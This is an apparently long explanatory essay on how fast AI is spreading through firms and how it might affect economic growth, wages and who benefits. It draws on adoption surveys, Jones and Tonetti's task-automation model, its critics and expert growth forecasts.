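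Their most striking example shows both how slowly people can take up a new capability and how quickly that can change. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1 percent of its users chose one on any given day. Then OpenAI released GPT-5, which decides for itself when to think, and the use of thinking models rose sharply. The earlier low use was partly due to an awkward menu, which OpenAI could remove in a single release, rather than to slow-changing habits alone.

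*Lab vs. Life* raises the possibility, more important for deep use, that AI might adapt itself to the job, whereas factories had to adapt to electric motors. A capable agent could read a firm's files, learn how its staff work and write software to connect its old systems. Firms that allowed this might drive slower competitors out of business. If AI did most of its own integration work, the dip in the J-curve would be short and shallow, and electrification would be a poor guide to the timing.

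People still do much of this work. OpenAI sends its own engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere to get its models working there. AI can probably take over a large part of that engineering. It is less clear how AI would settle who is liable for its mistakes, or persuade a department to accept shrinking by half. Governments and voters will also have a say.

New firms can avoid some of these problems because they have no old way of working to replace. JPMorganChase's *Understanding AI use by small businesses* found that 10 percent of small firms founded in 2025 were paying for AI within six months, while older firms had taken far longer to reach that level. Part of this gap exists because many older firms started when there was little AI to buy. But if start-ups that organise themselves around AI begin to take business from established firms, diffusion could speed up even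 if the established firms don't change.

Critics of the normal-technology thesis may still accept its timing. *AI is Not Normal Technology* grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong on whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. AI researchers also expect a long lag. In a 2023 survey, their median dates were 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour (cited in Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*). There is little reason to trust the length of that lag, because the date for full automation was 48 years earlier than in the previous survey.

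### How many businesses use AI

Estimates of how many businesses use AI range from a quarter to nearly nine in ten, mostly because surveys count different things. *Every AI Adoption Number Is True* (Brown, 2026) explains why three American surveys compared in a Federal Reserve note (2026) differ. The Census Bureau counts firms, so a landscaping company with ten workers counts as much as a bank with 40,000. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta weights firms by their number of employees, so if one executive reports that the bank uses AI somewhere, all 40,000 employees count toward the total. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) adds a survey by the consultancy McKinsey and an index from the payments company Ramp to the comparison.

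| Source | What counts as use | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | The firm used AI for any business function in the past two weeks | September to October 2026 | 24.6% of US firms |
| Real-Time Population Survey | A worker uses generative AI for the job | late 2025 | 41% of US workers |
| Ramp | The firm paid for an AI product that month | September 2026 | 55.9% of US firms in Ramp's data |
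| Yotzov and colleagues | The firm uses AI | November 2025 to January 2026 | 69% of firms in four countries |
| Atlanta Fed | The firm uses AI, weighted by employees | late 2025 | 78% |
| McKinsey | The organisation regularly uses AI for at least one function | May to June 2026 | nearly 90% of 1,719 respondents |

The Census Bureau's survey is the best guide to how fast firms are adopting AI, because it goes to about 200,000 businesses every two weeks. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok 2026) reports that the share of firms using AI "in producing goods or services" rose from 3.7 percent in September 2023 to about 10 percent in late 2025. But in November 2025 the Bureau changed the question to cover AI in any business function, and the figure jumped to about 18 percent.

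Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* shows that, with the new wording, the share rose from 17.3 percent in early November 2025 to 24.6 percent in early October 2026. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, Willison (2026) calculated a recent average of 40.7 percent for firms with at least 250 employees. He also noticed that on 19 October the Bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" in the question with "Super Intelligence" to comply with an executive order, which may disrupt the series again.

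The spread of a new technology often follows an S-curve, in which the ratio of users to non-users grows by a constant factor *g* each year. The time it takes to go from 10 to 90 percent is then:

years = ln 81 / ln *g*

For AI in American firms, *g* over those eleven months was about 1.65 a year, which gives roughly 9 years. For electric motors between 1899 and 1919, *g* was about 1.166, which gives 29 years. Firms are therefore signing up for AI about three times as fast as electrification spread. If the recent pace continued, half of American firms would be using AI by the end of 2028 and 90 percent by the middle of 2033.

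The comparison overstates AI's progress relative to electricity's, because the electricity figures measure the share of factory power that came from electric motors, while a firm counts as an AI user if one employee used it to draft one advertisement. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which analyses a special Census survey from the winter of 2025 to 2026, found that 57 percent of the firms using AI did so in three or fewer business functions. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. That is just under 4 percent of a 40-hour week, slightly less than the share of factory power that came from electric motors in 1899.

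Health care shows the same gap. The share of health and social care businesses using AI rose from 18.1 to 27.6 percent over the same eleven months, faster than in the economy as a whole. But a clinic that uses AI only to write letters counts as a user, so the rise is compatible with the idea that the risk of serious mistakes slows diffusion. ICCN's *The deployment has already happened*, a newsletter article on intensive care, cites an audit finding that hospitals routinely use fewer than 15 percent of the more than 1,200 AI medical devices that the FDA has cleared.

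### How much of the work AI can take over

Programmers have gone furthest in handing work to AI, and Anthropic's have gone further than most. Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to a securities filing that Infobae reported on in October. Daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times its 2024 level. Engineers increasingly direct and review Claude's work instead of writing code line by line. This reorganisation took less than two years from the release of Anthropic's coding agent in February 2025, far less time than factory owners took to reorganise around electricity.

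But Anthropic makes the product, its staff are enthusiasts, and nobody has to license its code before it runs. The gain in output is also much smaller than the gain in code, since the company estimated in August that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. Narayanan's explanation is that writing and debugging code was only about a third of software work, and the rest is deciding what to build, then testing it, delivering it and taking responsibility for it. If AI did that third instantly and nothing else changed, the whole job would go only 1.5 times as fast.

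For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI, a small research organisation, tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. It graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees, and no model met that standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. However, two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

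An average of 82 percent could still save an employee a lot of time, but the result suggests that someone has to check and finish what the models produce. On research tasks, the models tended to stick with their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better work by people. This makes it less likely that AI will soon handle its own integration, because an agent that overrates its work will not notice when it fits badly into a business.

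Medicine has the widest gap between what AI can do in a test and what people let it do. *Building Medical Superintelligence* describes a study that Microsoft published in *Science* on 22 October 2026. Microsoft's AI system MAI-DxO and a group of generalist doctors worked through simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests until they settled on a diagnosis. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI was right 83 percent of the time, while the doctors, who could use reference materials, were right 36 percent of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the AI scored 80 percent and the doctors 47 percent.

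These differences are large, and the emergency cases make it hard to attribute them to rare diseases. But in a simulation, every question gets an answer and every test result is available on request. Real patients forget symptoms or leave before the results arrive, and a generalist can send a puzzling case to a specialist. Epic's sepsis tool also did well at first, then did worse when hospitals used it. The next step would be a trial in which randomly chosen clinics use the system on real patients and researchers count missed diagnoses, unnecessary tests and deaths.

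### What would show that diffusion is fast or slow

Fast sign-ups are consistent with both sides' views, so settling the dispute requires measuring whether deep use spreads as quickly. The table uses the S-curve formula to project three measures to the end of 2030, once at the speed of electrification and once at the recent speed of sign-ups among American firms.

| Measure | Latest figure | End of 2030 at the speed of electrification | End of 2030 at the speed of recent sign-ups |
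|---|---|---|---|
| US firms that used AI in the past two weeks | 24.6% | 39% | 74% |
| Executives' use of AI in a 40-hour week | 1.5 hours | 3 hours | 13 hours |
| Executives who report some effect on productivity | 11% | 21% | 61% |

If about three quarters of firms use AI in 2030 but few executives report any effect on productivity, the pattern will resemble the early years of electricity, when firms put new motors in old factories. If most executives report an effect, diffusion is running well ahead of the historical pattern. A reported fall in productivity would also count as an effect, because it could be the start of a J-curve, in which productivity falls before it rises. Hours of use will become a poorer measure as agents do more work unattended, so surveys should also measure the share of tasks AI completes.

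Firms' plans give an earlier hint of wider use. Between December 2025 and May 2026, 20 to 23 percent of firms expected to be using AI within six months, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). By early October, 24.6 percent were using it. A sudden rise in planned use would therefore be worth taking seriously. It would be even more significant if businesses needed less time and outside help to get each new generation of AI into routine use, because that would mean AI was starting to do the integration itself.

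Diagnosis is a good test for work where mistakes can do serious harm. If, by October 2031, five years after Microsoft's study, most hospitals in at least one large country routinely let AI propose diagnoses, and trials show that patients do better as a result, Narayanan and Kapoor would have been wrong about medicine. If hospitals still use AI mainly for notes and letters by then, a forecast that AI will transform health care within a decade should allow much more time for this step.

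## How to estimate the effect on economic growth

Even if AI spreads quickly, the economy may not grow much faster. Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected AI to raise their firms' labour productivity by 1.4 percent over three years, or about half a percentage point a year. Some economists think AI could eventually push world growth above 30 percent a year, the usual threshold for *explosive growth*. The difference matters greatly for promises such as an end to poverty, because the world economy would become almost fourteen times as large in ten years at 30 percent growth, compared with about a third larger at today's 3 percent.

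### Why full automation could make growth explode

Income per person in the richest countries has grown at a steady rate for 150 years, but *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) points out that the growth of the world economy has accelerated a lot over the past 10,000 years. A common explanation is that more output fed more people, more people had more ideas, and the ideas raised output again. This loop broke when people began to have fewer children as they grew richer. AI and robots could restore it, because a richer economy can build more of them.

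If machines did all the production, including making more machines, they could multiply for as long as their owners reinvested the proceeds. If they also did all the research, each generation would be better than the last. The economists Trammell and Korinek reviewed the theory and concluded that automating production alone would raise growth dramatically. Automating research would speed up the change, but might not cause it alone.

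A simple calculation shows how much depends on reinvestment and on better machines. Let *B* be the yearly output of one unit of capital, meaning machines and buildings, in an economy that no longer needs workers. People invest a share *i* of output, a share δ of the capital wears out each year, and *B* improves at a rate *b*. Then:

growth of output = *i* × *B* − δ + *b*

In the United States, people invest about 20 percent of output, and about 5 percent of capital wears out each year. The capital stock is worth about two and a half years of output, so *B* is 0.4. Suppose machines could keep *B* at that level without any workers.

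| Share of output invested | Yearly improvement in machines | Growth at the start | Years until growth reaches 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | none | 3% | never |
| 20% | 4.1% | 7% | 33 |
| 20% | 10% | 13% | 11 |
| 40% | none | 11% | never |
| 40% | 4.1% | 15% | 16 |
| 40% | 10% | 21% | 4 to 5 |

The 4.1 percent is roughly how fast machines have improved in American business as a whole, and the 10 percent is roughly the rate in the computer industry, according to estimates discussed below. Replacing every worker with a machine that is no better would leave growth at an ordinary 3 percent. Growth explodes only if machines keep improving or their owners invest nearly everything they earn. The table also assumes that land, minerals and energy never run short.

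In some models, growth explodes much sooner. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model an economy in which advances in one field help researchers in others, while higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if these two effects together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. In a simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5 percent automation elsewhere lead to a singularity, meaning that output in the model becomes infinite, within six years. Bottlenecks do not change this result if machines take over tasks fast enough, but economists disagree about whether they will.

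The philosopher Toby Ord raises a more basic objection in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). He shows that output cannot become infinite in a finite time unless the time per round of the feedback loop shrinks rapidly towards zero. If each round takes a year, and output doubles in the first year, triples in the second and quadruples in the third, growth keeps accelerating but output is finite in every year. This seems a more realistic picture of an explosion, since people still have to build chips and power stations, though the difference might not matter to anyone living through it.

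### Why computers did not speed up growth

American income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1870. Electric light, engines, antibiotics and the internet all arrived in that time without changing the long-run rate. The Stanford economist Charles Jones considers two possibilities in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) and in a talk of the same name. Each of these inventions may have only kept growth from slowing, in which case AI may only keep it at 2 percent for a while longer. Or growth may accelerate, but slowly, because of weak links, the tasks that limit output even when AI speeds up the rest.

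A desktop computer today has about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times as productive. The computer can invert a matrix in an instant, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Economists use the name "O-ring theory" for the idea that one weak part can limit a whole system. The name comes from the rubber seals that failed in the cold and destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, which would have exploded even if every other part had been perfect.

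Spending on computers fits this account. Computers' share of American business income rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent, even though computers are now everywhere. Their prices fell faster than people found new uses for them.

### Jones and Tonetti's production function

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, turn the idea of weak links into two equations:

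*Y* = *Z* [∫ α(*i*) *Y*(*i*)^((σ−1)/σ) d*i*]^(σ/(σ−1)), with σ < 1

*Y*(*i*) = ψ_K(*i*) *K*(*i*) + ψ_L(*i*) *L*(*i*)

*Y* is the output of the economy and *Y*(*i*) is how much of task *i* gets done. α(*i*) is the task's importance, and *Z* covers everything else that affects productivity. In the second equation, *K*(*i*) machines and *L*(*i*) workers do the task, and each ψ is how much one machine or one worker gets done. Because the two amounts add up, a firm automates the task once machines can do it for less than workers.

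Machines can fully replace people within a task, but one task cannot easily replace another. The elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is the percentage increase in firms' use of one task, relative to the others, when its relative price falls by 1 percent. Suppose the price of a task falls to a tenth of its original level. If σ is 1, firms use ten times as much of it and spend the same as before. If σ is 0.3, they use only twice as much and spend 80 percent less.

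Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3, though they have no direct measurement of it. Economists have estimated how easily capital replaces labour, mostly finding values between 0.3 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti argue that σ must be lower than these estimates because the firms in those data could also automate tasks. Benjamin Jones's main example for research corresponds to a σ of 0.5.

### What unlimited output would be worth

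Suppose AI made some tasks so cheap that everyone could have unlimited amounts of them. With σ below one, the exponent in the first equation is negative, so a task with unlimited output contributes nothing to the sum, just as an instant train ride adds nothing to the length of a journey. If those tasks used to make up a share *s* of the economy, and nothing else changes, output is multiplied by:

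(1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ))

When σ is 0.5, this is 1/(1 − *s*). Software makes up about 2 percent of the American economy, so unlimited software would make Americans only about 2 percent richer.

| Share of the economy with unlimited output (*s*) | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| 33% | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 50% | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
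| 90% | 1.8 | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 99% | 3.2 | 7.2 | 100 | 1 million |

Most of the gain comes from automating the last tasks. In the column for 0.5, automating the first half of the economy adds output equal to one present-day economy. Automating the next 40 percent adds eight more, and automating the 9 percent after that adds another ninety. A forecaster who expects AI to do 99 percent of all work would therefore predict ten times as much output as one who expects it to do 90 percent.

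The table also shows how sensitive the result is to σ. Jones and Tonetti estimate that all cognitive work makes up roughly a third of the economy. Unlimited amounts of it would raise output by 19 percent if σ is 0.3, but more than triple it if σ is 0.75. In the summer 2026 version of Charles Jones's essay, cognitive work makes up half of all inputs and the gain is again 19 percent, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). That fits a σ of 0.2.

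These small gains depend on the assumption that the amount of work done on the remaining tasks stays fixed, so the accountants and programmers whom AI replaces do nothing afterwards. If they all moved to the remaining tasks and did them as well as the people already there, the exponent would be 1/(1 − σ). Unlimited cognitive work would then raise output by 78 percent instead of 19 percent. Over ten years, that is about 6 percent of extra growth a year instead of 1.8 percent. (With σ at 0.5, the exponent is 2. This is why there is a square in Benjamin Jones's formula for research, where the laboratory moves its whole budget to the remaining tasks.) The actual gain is probably somewhere in between, since an accountant can learn to rewire a house, but retraining takes time.

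### How Jones and Tonetti measured past automation

To use the model for forecasts, Jones and Tonetti needed to know how fast machines have taken over tasks in the past. For each industry, they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list at least a hundred tasks that the industry has always needed and that people could do by hand, such as engine assembly in car factories. ChatGPT then estimated how far machines had taken over each task in each decade. For American business as a whole, the estimated automated share was 33 percent in 1950, 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023. Each year, machines took over about 1.7 percent of the tasks that people were still doing.

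Jones and Tonetti combined this rate with official statistics. Between 1950 and 2023, total factor productivity in American business grew by 1.2 percent a year. They split that growth into two parts:

productivity growth = baseline + capital's share of income × machines' lead

The baseline covers improvement in how well people do their tasks without machines, plus any other source of growth. It was about −0.1 percent a year. A figure near zero is plausible, because a graduate without a computer probably writes essays no better today than in 1950. Capital's share of income averaged 35 percent, so machines must have improved about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. In the computer industry, the difference was 9.5 points a year.

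Jones and Tonetti estimate that if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 and only improved the machines they already had, 87 percent of the productivity growth since then would have been lost. Better machines help most when they take over more tasks. The evidence for this result is shaky, however. It relies on estimates from ChatGPT, which Jones and Tonetti themselves call a "heroic measurement". When they halve the rate of automation, the machines' lead in business as a whole drops from 3.6 points to 0.1. Historians could check a sample of ChatGPT's answers against factory records. Until someone does, the 3.6 figure should carry wide error bars.

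The figure has already changed. According to Balsinde (2026), Jones and Tonetti put the lead at 5 points in a February seminar. The 29 March version of their paper, *Past Automation and Future AI*, came about six weeks later and warns on its first page that the numbers may change.

### Two simulations of the future

For the forecast, Jones and Tonetti added research to the model. Output funds research, which produces ideas that improve machines much more than they improve people. The better machines take over more tasks, including research tasks, which raises output and funds more research. They ran the model twice, first with machines improving as they have in American business as a whole, then with machines everywhere improving as they have in the computer industry.

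| | History continues | Everything improves like computers |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead over people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Growth at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Growth later | 2.5% by 2075 | 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Income compared with steady 2% growth | 13% higher in 2060 | about 2.4 times as high in 2040 |
| If machines can eventually do every task | explosion, but not for at least 75 years | unlimited income just before 2060 |

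In slides dated 1 May 2026, Charles Jones raised most of these numbers slightly. Growth now reaches 2.6 percent in the slow simulation, up from 2.5 percent, and 13 percent by 2040 in the fast one. Growth does not come near 30 percent within ten years in either simulation.

Jones and Tonetti also tried a version in which people always have to do 3 percent of the tasks. In the slow simulation, this makes no visible difference for 75 years, after which growth falls back towards half a percent a year, the rate at which people improve. In the fast simulation, it prevents the explosion. So whether a few tasks will always need people hardly affects a forecast for 2040, although it matters a great deal for the distant future.

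How far growth eventually accelerates depends on a number that Jones and Tonetti call Φ. If research spending grows by 1 percent a year, the resulting ideas eventually make income per person grow by Φ percent a year. Higher income then pays for more research, which starts another round. With Φ at 0.95, as in the slow simulation, the rounds add 0.95, 0.90, 0.86 and so on, for a total of 19. So if the population grows by 1 percent a year, income per person eventually grows by 19 percent a year, even though this simulation simply continues history. Reaching that rate takes centuries, however, and with Φ at 0.90 the final rate would be only 9 percent. In the fast simulation Φ is about 2, so each round is larger than the last and growth explodes. Even then it takes decades, because people still have to do some of the tasks until machines can.

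Jones and Tonetti regard the two simulations as extremes and expect something in between. The fast one is easy to test early because its growth rate is more than twice the historical rate from the first year. If American growth is still close to 2 percent in 2030, the fast simulation will have been wrong at least about when growth speeds up.

### What the critics would change

Dominic Coey and Peter McCluskey both think the model produces slow growth because of the assumptions Jones and Tonetti put into it. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), Coey wrote about an earlier version, but his objections also apply to the March version. He observes that nothing in the model is specific to AI, and that a growth economist would have recognised its building blocks ten years ago.

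In the model, new ideas improve machines at all tasks together. Coey points out that in practice inventors have a strong incentive to work on the tasks that hold back the rest. If σ is low, firms spend an ever larger share of their money on the tasks that machines cannot do, so a machine that did one of them would make its inventor very rich. The argument is good, but inventors had the same incentive between 1950 and 2023, when they achieved the 1.7 percent a year. Coey needs a reason why they will do better now. His best one is that AI may make research itself more productive by finding and combining earlier work, whereas Jones and Tonetti assume that ideas keep getting harder to find at the historical rate.

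Coey also notes that the model has only one stock of ideas, so AI research cannot advance faster than everything else, the way it would under recursive self-improvement. He suggests adding "digital workers" to the equation, which firms could multiply much faster than people. That would matter less than it seems, because machines in the model can already replace people completely in any task they are good enough at. A digital worker is just a very good machine, and it speeds up growth a lot only if it can do the tasks that people still do, many of which are physical.

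McCluskey disputes this point on his blog, Bayesian Investor. He expects robots that can do general labour as well as a typical person by about 2030, and growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. Jones and Tonetti list tasks that people will probably do for decades, such as running a kindergarten class, rewiring an old building or helping a confused patient with dementia through the night. McCluskey thinks AI will be better than people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks economic growth requires. He argues that AI that can transfer what it learns from one task to another broke the historical trend about a decade ago, and that Jones and Tonetti could hardly have noticed because their data end between 2017 and 2023.

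Jones and Tonetti's data, in which people still did 19 percent of tasks in 2023, make it possible to estimate how sharp that break would have to be. If machines keep taking over 1.7 percent of the remaining tasks each year, the historical rate, people's share will take about 41 years to halve. For it to fall to 1 percent by 2030, machines would have to take over about a third of the remaining tasks every year, about twenty times the historical rate and eight times the rate in the computer industry.

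McCluskey's main evidence that this could happen is that the length of the tasks AI completes in METR's tests is growing rapidly. He also cites some promising work on robot dexterity. METR tests work done on computers, so its results are weak evidence about work in kitchens and on building sites. Charles Jones's counterexample is the self-driving car, which is still spreading slowly more than twenty years after the Pentagon's research agency held its 2005 race for driverless vehicles. McCluskey could fairly answer that those cars had to be programmed and trained only for driving. His date still looks too early, but a rate that ChatGPT estimated from data ending in 2023 gives little reason to rule out 2040.

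If he is right about robots, most of the delay disappears. The earlier calculation for an economy without workers would apply from 2030 on. If machines improved as fast as they do in the computer industry, growth would reach 30 percent in about 2041 with 20 percent of output invested, or in about 2035 with 40 percent invested. If they improved only as fast as in business as a whole, growth would reach 30 percent in 2063 with the lower investment rate, or in 2046 with the higher one. So McCluskey's forecast for 2040 depends on early robots and either fast improvement or a lot of investment.

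Automation might also stall after robots have taken over most physical work. If AI and robots provided unlimited amounts of everything except tasks worth 5 percent of the economy, and σ were 0.3, output would rise 3.6-fold. Spread over fifteen years, that rise would add about 9 percentage points a year to growth, after which growth would fall back. No rich country has ever grown that fast for that long.

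McCluskey goes too far when he writes that the elasticity stops mattering once human labour is no longer the bottleneck. He expects other limits, such as energy, to take its place, and a shortage of electricity holds back the rest of the economy just as a shortage of workers does. An energy shortage can be fixed sooner, though, because a power station takes a few years to build, while a new worker takes about twenty years to raise and train.

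### What economists and AI experts forecast

In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu published what became the best-known low estimate. He expected that within ten years firms would find it profitable to use AI for tasks worth about 4.6 percent of the economy, and would save about 14 percent of the cost of those tasks. Multiplying the two gives a productivity gain of about 0.7 percent over the decade, or less than 0.1 percentage points a year. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same method with other inputs and got about 0.7 percentage points a year, ten times as much. Both estimates are now out of date because they were about the AI of the time, which could not work alone for hours or do research.

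The survey in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* is larger and more recent. Between mid-October 2025 and the end of February 2026, the institute and its partners asked four groups about the American economy: 69 economists, 52 experts from AI companies and policy organisations, 38 forecasters with an excellent record and 401 members of the public. The economists included Nobel Prize winners and specialists in AI and technological change.

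The survey described several scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the moderate scenario, AI can run laboratories with some supervision and finish coding tasks that take a person five days, and robots can do basic household jobs. In the rapid scenario, AI runs companies as well as a competent chief executive, and robots do nearly all household and factory tasks faster than people. On average, economists gave the moderate scenario a 47 percent chance and the rapid one 14 percent. The AI experts gave the two a combined 62 percent, close to the economists' 61.

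The growth forecasts were just as close together. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in the academic paper on the survey, report a median forecast of 2.5 percent a year in every group, including employees of AI companies. This is higher than the 2.0 percent that government agencies and private forecasters typically expect over the medium run, but far from explosive. For the rapid scenario, the economists' median rose to 3.5 percent, and experts in general expected around 4 percent. Even growth of 3.5 percent would make a large difference over time, as the American economy would be worth $54.7 trillion in 2050 instead of $43.7 trillion.

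Economists who expected little change mentioned slow diffusion, an ageing population, trade wars, and the years it takes to build power plants and data centres. They were also very unsure, with an 80 percent range of 1 to 7 percent for growth in 2050 in the rapid scenario.

Even 7 percent looks low for a world in which robots do nearly all factory work and AI can run the companies. In the calculation for an economy without workers, growth starts at 7 percent with ordinary investment and progress in machines, and then rises. An economist can defend 3.5 percent by arguing that people will keep doing some essential tasks, or that governments and firms will make little use of what AI can do. But those are separate forecasts that need their own evidence. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed mainly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how soon it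 would arrive. News of a more capable model may therefore do little to resolve the disagreement.

The survey closed in February 2026, before AI disproved Erdős's conjecture, helped prove the Riemann hypothesis or led a quarter of Anthropic's research. Respondents might now give the rapid scenario more than a 14 percent chance, but it is less clear that they would change their views on growth.

### What productivity statistics can show

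Some economists think the effect of AI already shows in official statistics. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Imas (2026) at first wrote that the gains from AI found in individual studies had not reached the statistics for the whole economy. In March 2026, after a big upward revision of those statistics, he wrote that they were showing signs of AI. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* argues more cautiously that any lasting effect would probably take years to appear in the data.

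A revision of that size is a reason for caution, since the next one could go the other way. Even accurate figures do not show why productivity rose. Output per hour rises when firms lay off their least productive workers or buy more equipment. Total factor productivity accounts for the equipment but takes longer to calculate. A real gain can also stay hidden for years while firms reorganise, a pattern called the J-curve. Statisticians can miss gains too, for example when an AI service gets much better at the same price and they record only the price.

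Ordinary year-to-year noise also makes a rise in average productivity growth hard to detect. Suppose growth in a single year typically differs from its long-run average by 1.5 percentage points. To be about 95 percent sure that the average has risen by *d* points, an observer needs roughly (3/*d*)² years of data.

| Rise in yearly growth | Who expects a rise of about this size | Years of data needed |
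|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | Acemoglu in 2024 (upper limit) | 900 |
| 0.5 points | Executives in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues | 36 |
| 1 point | | 9 |
| 2.2 points | Jones and Tonetti's fast simulation, from its first year | 2 |

Productivity statistics are therefore useful for testing whether growth is exploding, but for little else. Two or three years of American growth above 4 percent, outside a recovery from recession, would be strong evidence for the fast simulation. A few good or bad quarters prove very little.

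Growth figures are also a poor test of whether AI delivers its promised medical benefits. Conversable Economist suggests that longer and healthier lives may be worth more to people than anything AI does for growth. GDP counts what people pay for, so a cheap pill that prevented Alzheimer's disease could lower GDP for a while because families would stop paying for years of care.

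## How to judge who would benefit

Growth figures don't show who gets the money. Suppose nine households earn $50,000 a year each and a tenth earns $550,000. If the tenth household's income doubles and the other nine incomes stay the same, average income rises by 55 percent. Anyone judging a forecast of a much better world should therefore ask what happens to the median household, the one in the middle. They should also ask about people whose work loses value and people in poor countries.

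### How gains spread and how they concentrate

AI can benefit people who own no part of an AI company. Competition can force firms to pass on savings as lower prices. People can get free expert help that they used to pay for or do without, such as having a lease reviewed. Governments can also tax the gains and distribute the revenue.

Income statistics mostly don't measure the value of free expertise. Ruan (2026) points out in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* that people can benefit enormously from a digital product that costs almost nothing. But cheap goods help less if scarce ones become more expensive. If AI eliminated 30 percent of a family's expenses, but rent, which was another 35 percent, rose by half, the rent increase would use up more than half of the savings.

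Gains concentrate when machines replace workers instead of helping them, because the money that used to pay wages goes to the owners of the machines, chips and land. Workers who keep their jobs can also lose out, since it's hard to bargain for a raise when software could replace you.

*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the investment firm Apollo, may contain an early sign of this. It reports 6.7 percent weaker real wage growth after 2023 in occupations where people use Claude heavily, but no detectable job losses. The lowest earners did worst. However, another 2026 study, cited in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey paper, found that wages in the sectors most exposed to AI had not fallen, so the question is open.

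### When automation raises wages

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) works out when automation raises wages and when it lowers them. As in Jones and Tonetti's model, all tasks are essential, and machines gradually become able to do more of them. Automating a task raises output, which makes the remaining human work more valuable. But it also crowds workers into fewer tasks, which makes their work less scarce.

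Let *a* be the share of tasks that machines can do, and *k* the amount of work all the machines can do compared with all the workers. With an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5, Korinek and Suh's equations give this wage:

wage = [(1 − *a*) / (*a*²/*k* + (1 − *a*)²)]²

A wage of 1 is what people earn when they do everything by hand. Further automation raises wages as long as:

1 − *a* > 1/√(1 + *k*)

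Beyond that point, wages fall. Once people's share of the tasks falls to 1/(1 + *k*), some people have to do the same tasks as machines and can earn only what a machine would, which is 1 again.

| Share of tasks machines can do | Wage if *k* = 1 | Wage if *k* = 10 | Wage if *k* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 30% | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 50% | 1 | 3.3 | 3.9 |
| 70% | 1 | 4.7 | 10 |
| 90% | 1 | 1.2 | 31 |
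| 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Korinek and Suh describe this as a race between automation and the accumulation of capital. Suppose machines can do 70 percent of tasks and *k* is 10, so the wage is 4.7. If machines become able to do 90 percent and nobody builds more of them, the wage drops to 1.2. To keep it at 4.7, *k* has to rise to about 22. That requires the machines' capacity to grow by about 4 percent a year, an ordinary rate, if the change takes twenty years, but by 17 percent a year if it takes five. So automation that would raise wages if spread over decades can cut them if it happens quickly.

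Korinek and Suh simulate full automation within twenty years and within five. In both cases, growth is far higher than today but wages collapse. Korinek's *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) reports that growth eventually reaches 18 percent a year, and that in the faster case wages collapse from the third year. The outcome is better if a burst of automation leaves many tasks to people, because wages recover once enough machines exist. Wages could also keep rising if people insisted on human judges and priests. Shortages of land or minerals would make the outcome worse.

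The basic model treats all workers as alike. In reality, electricians' wages could rise while accountants' wages fall. In an extension of the model with different kinds of workers, a shrinking group of star workers earns more and more while most people's work loses value.

Even if wages collapse, people who own the machines need not be poor. With *k* at 10 and every task automated, output is 11 times its starting level. Workers as a group earn an amount equal to the starting output, and the owners of machines earn 10 times that. If everybody owned an equal share of the machines, everybody would be 11 times as rich as at the start.

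Workers' share of income can fall without their pay falling. In the model in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), more AI lowers workers' share if the elasticity of substitution between labour and AI is above 1, but it lowers wages only if the elasticity is above about 3. Between those values, workers get a smaller share of total income, but total income grows fast enough to leave them better off.

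### What economists forecast for American households

The survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, whose growth forecasts were modest even if AI progresses rapidly, also covered jobs, incomes and wealth. The table gives the economists' median forecasts.

| | Latest figure in the survey | 2050, overall forecast | 2050, if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of adults working or looking for work | 62.6% | 58.3% | 55% |
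| Workers' share of national income | 55% | 50% | 45% |
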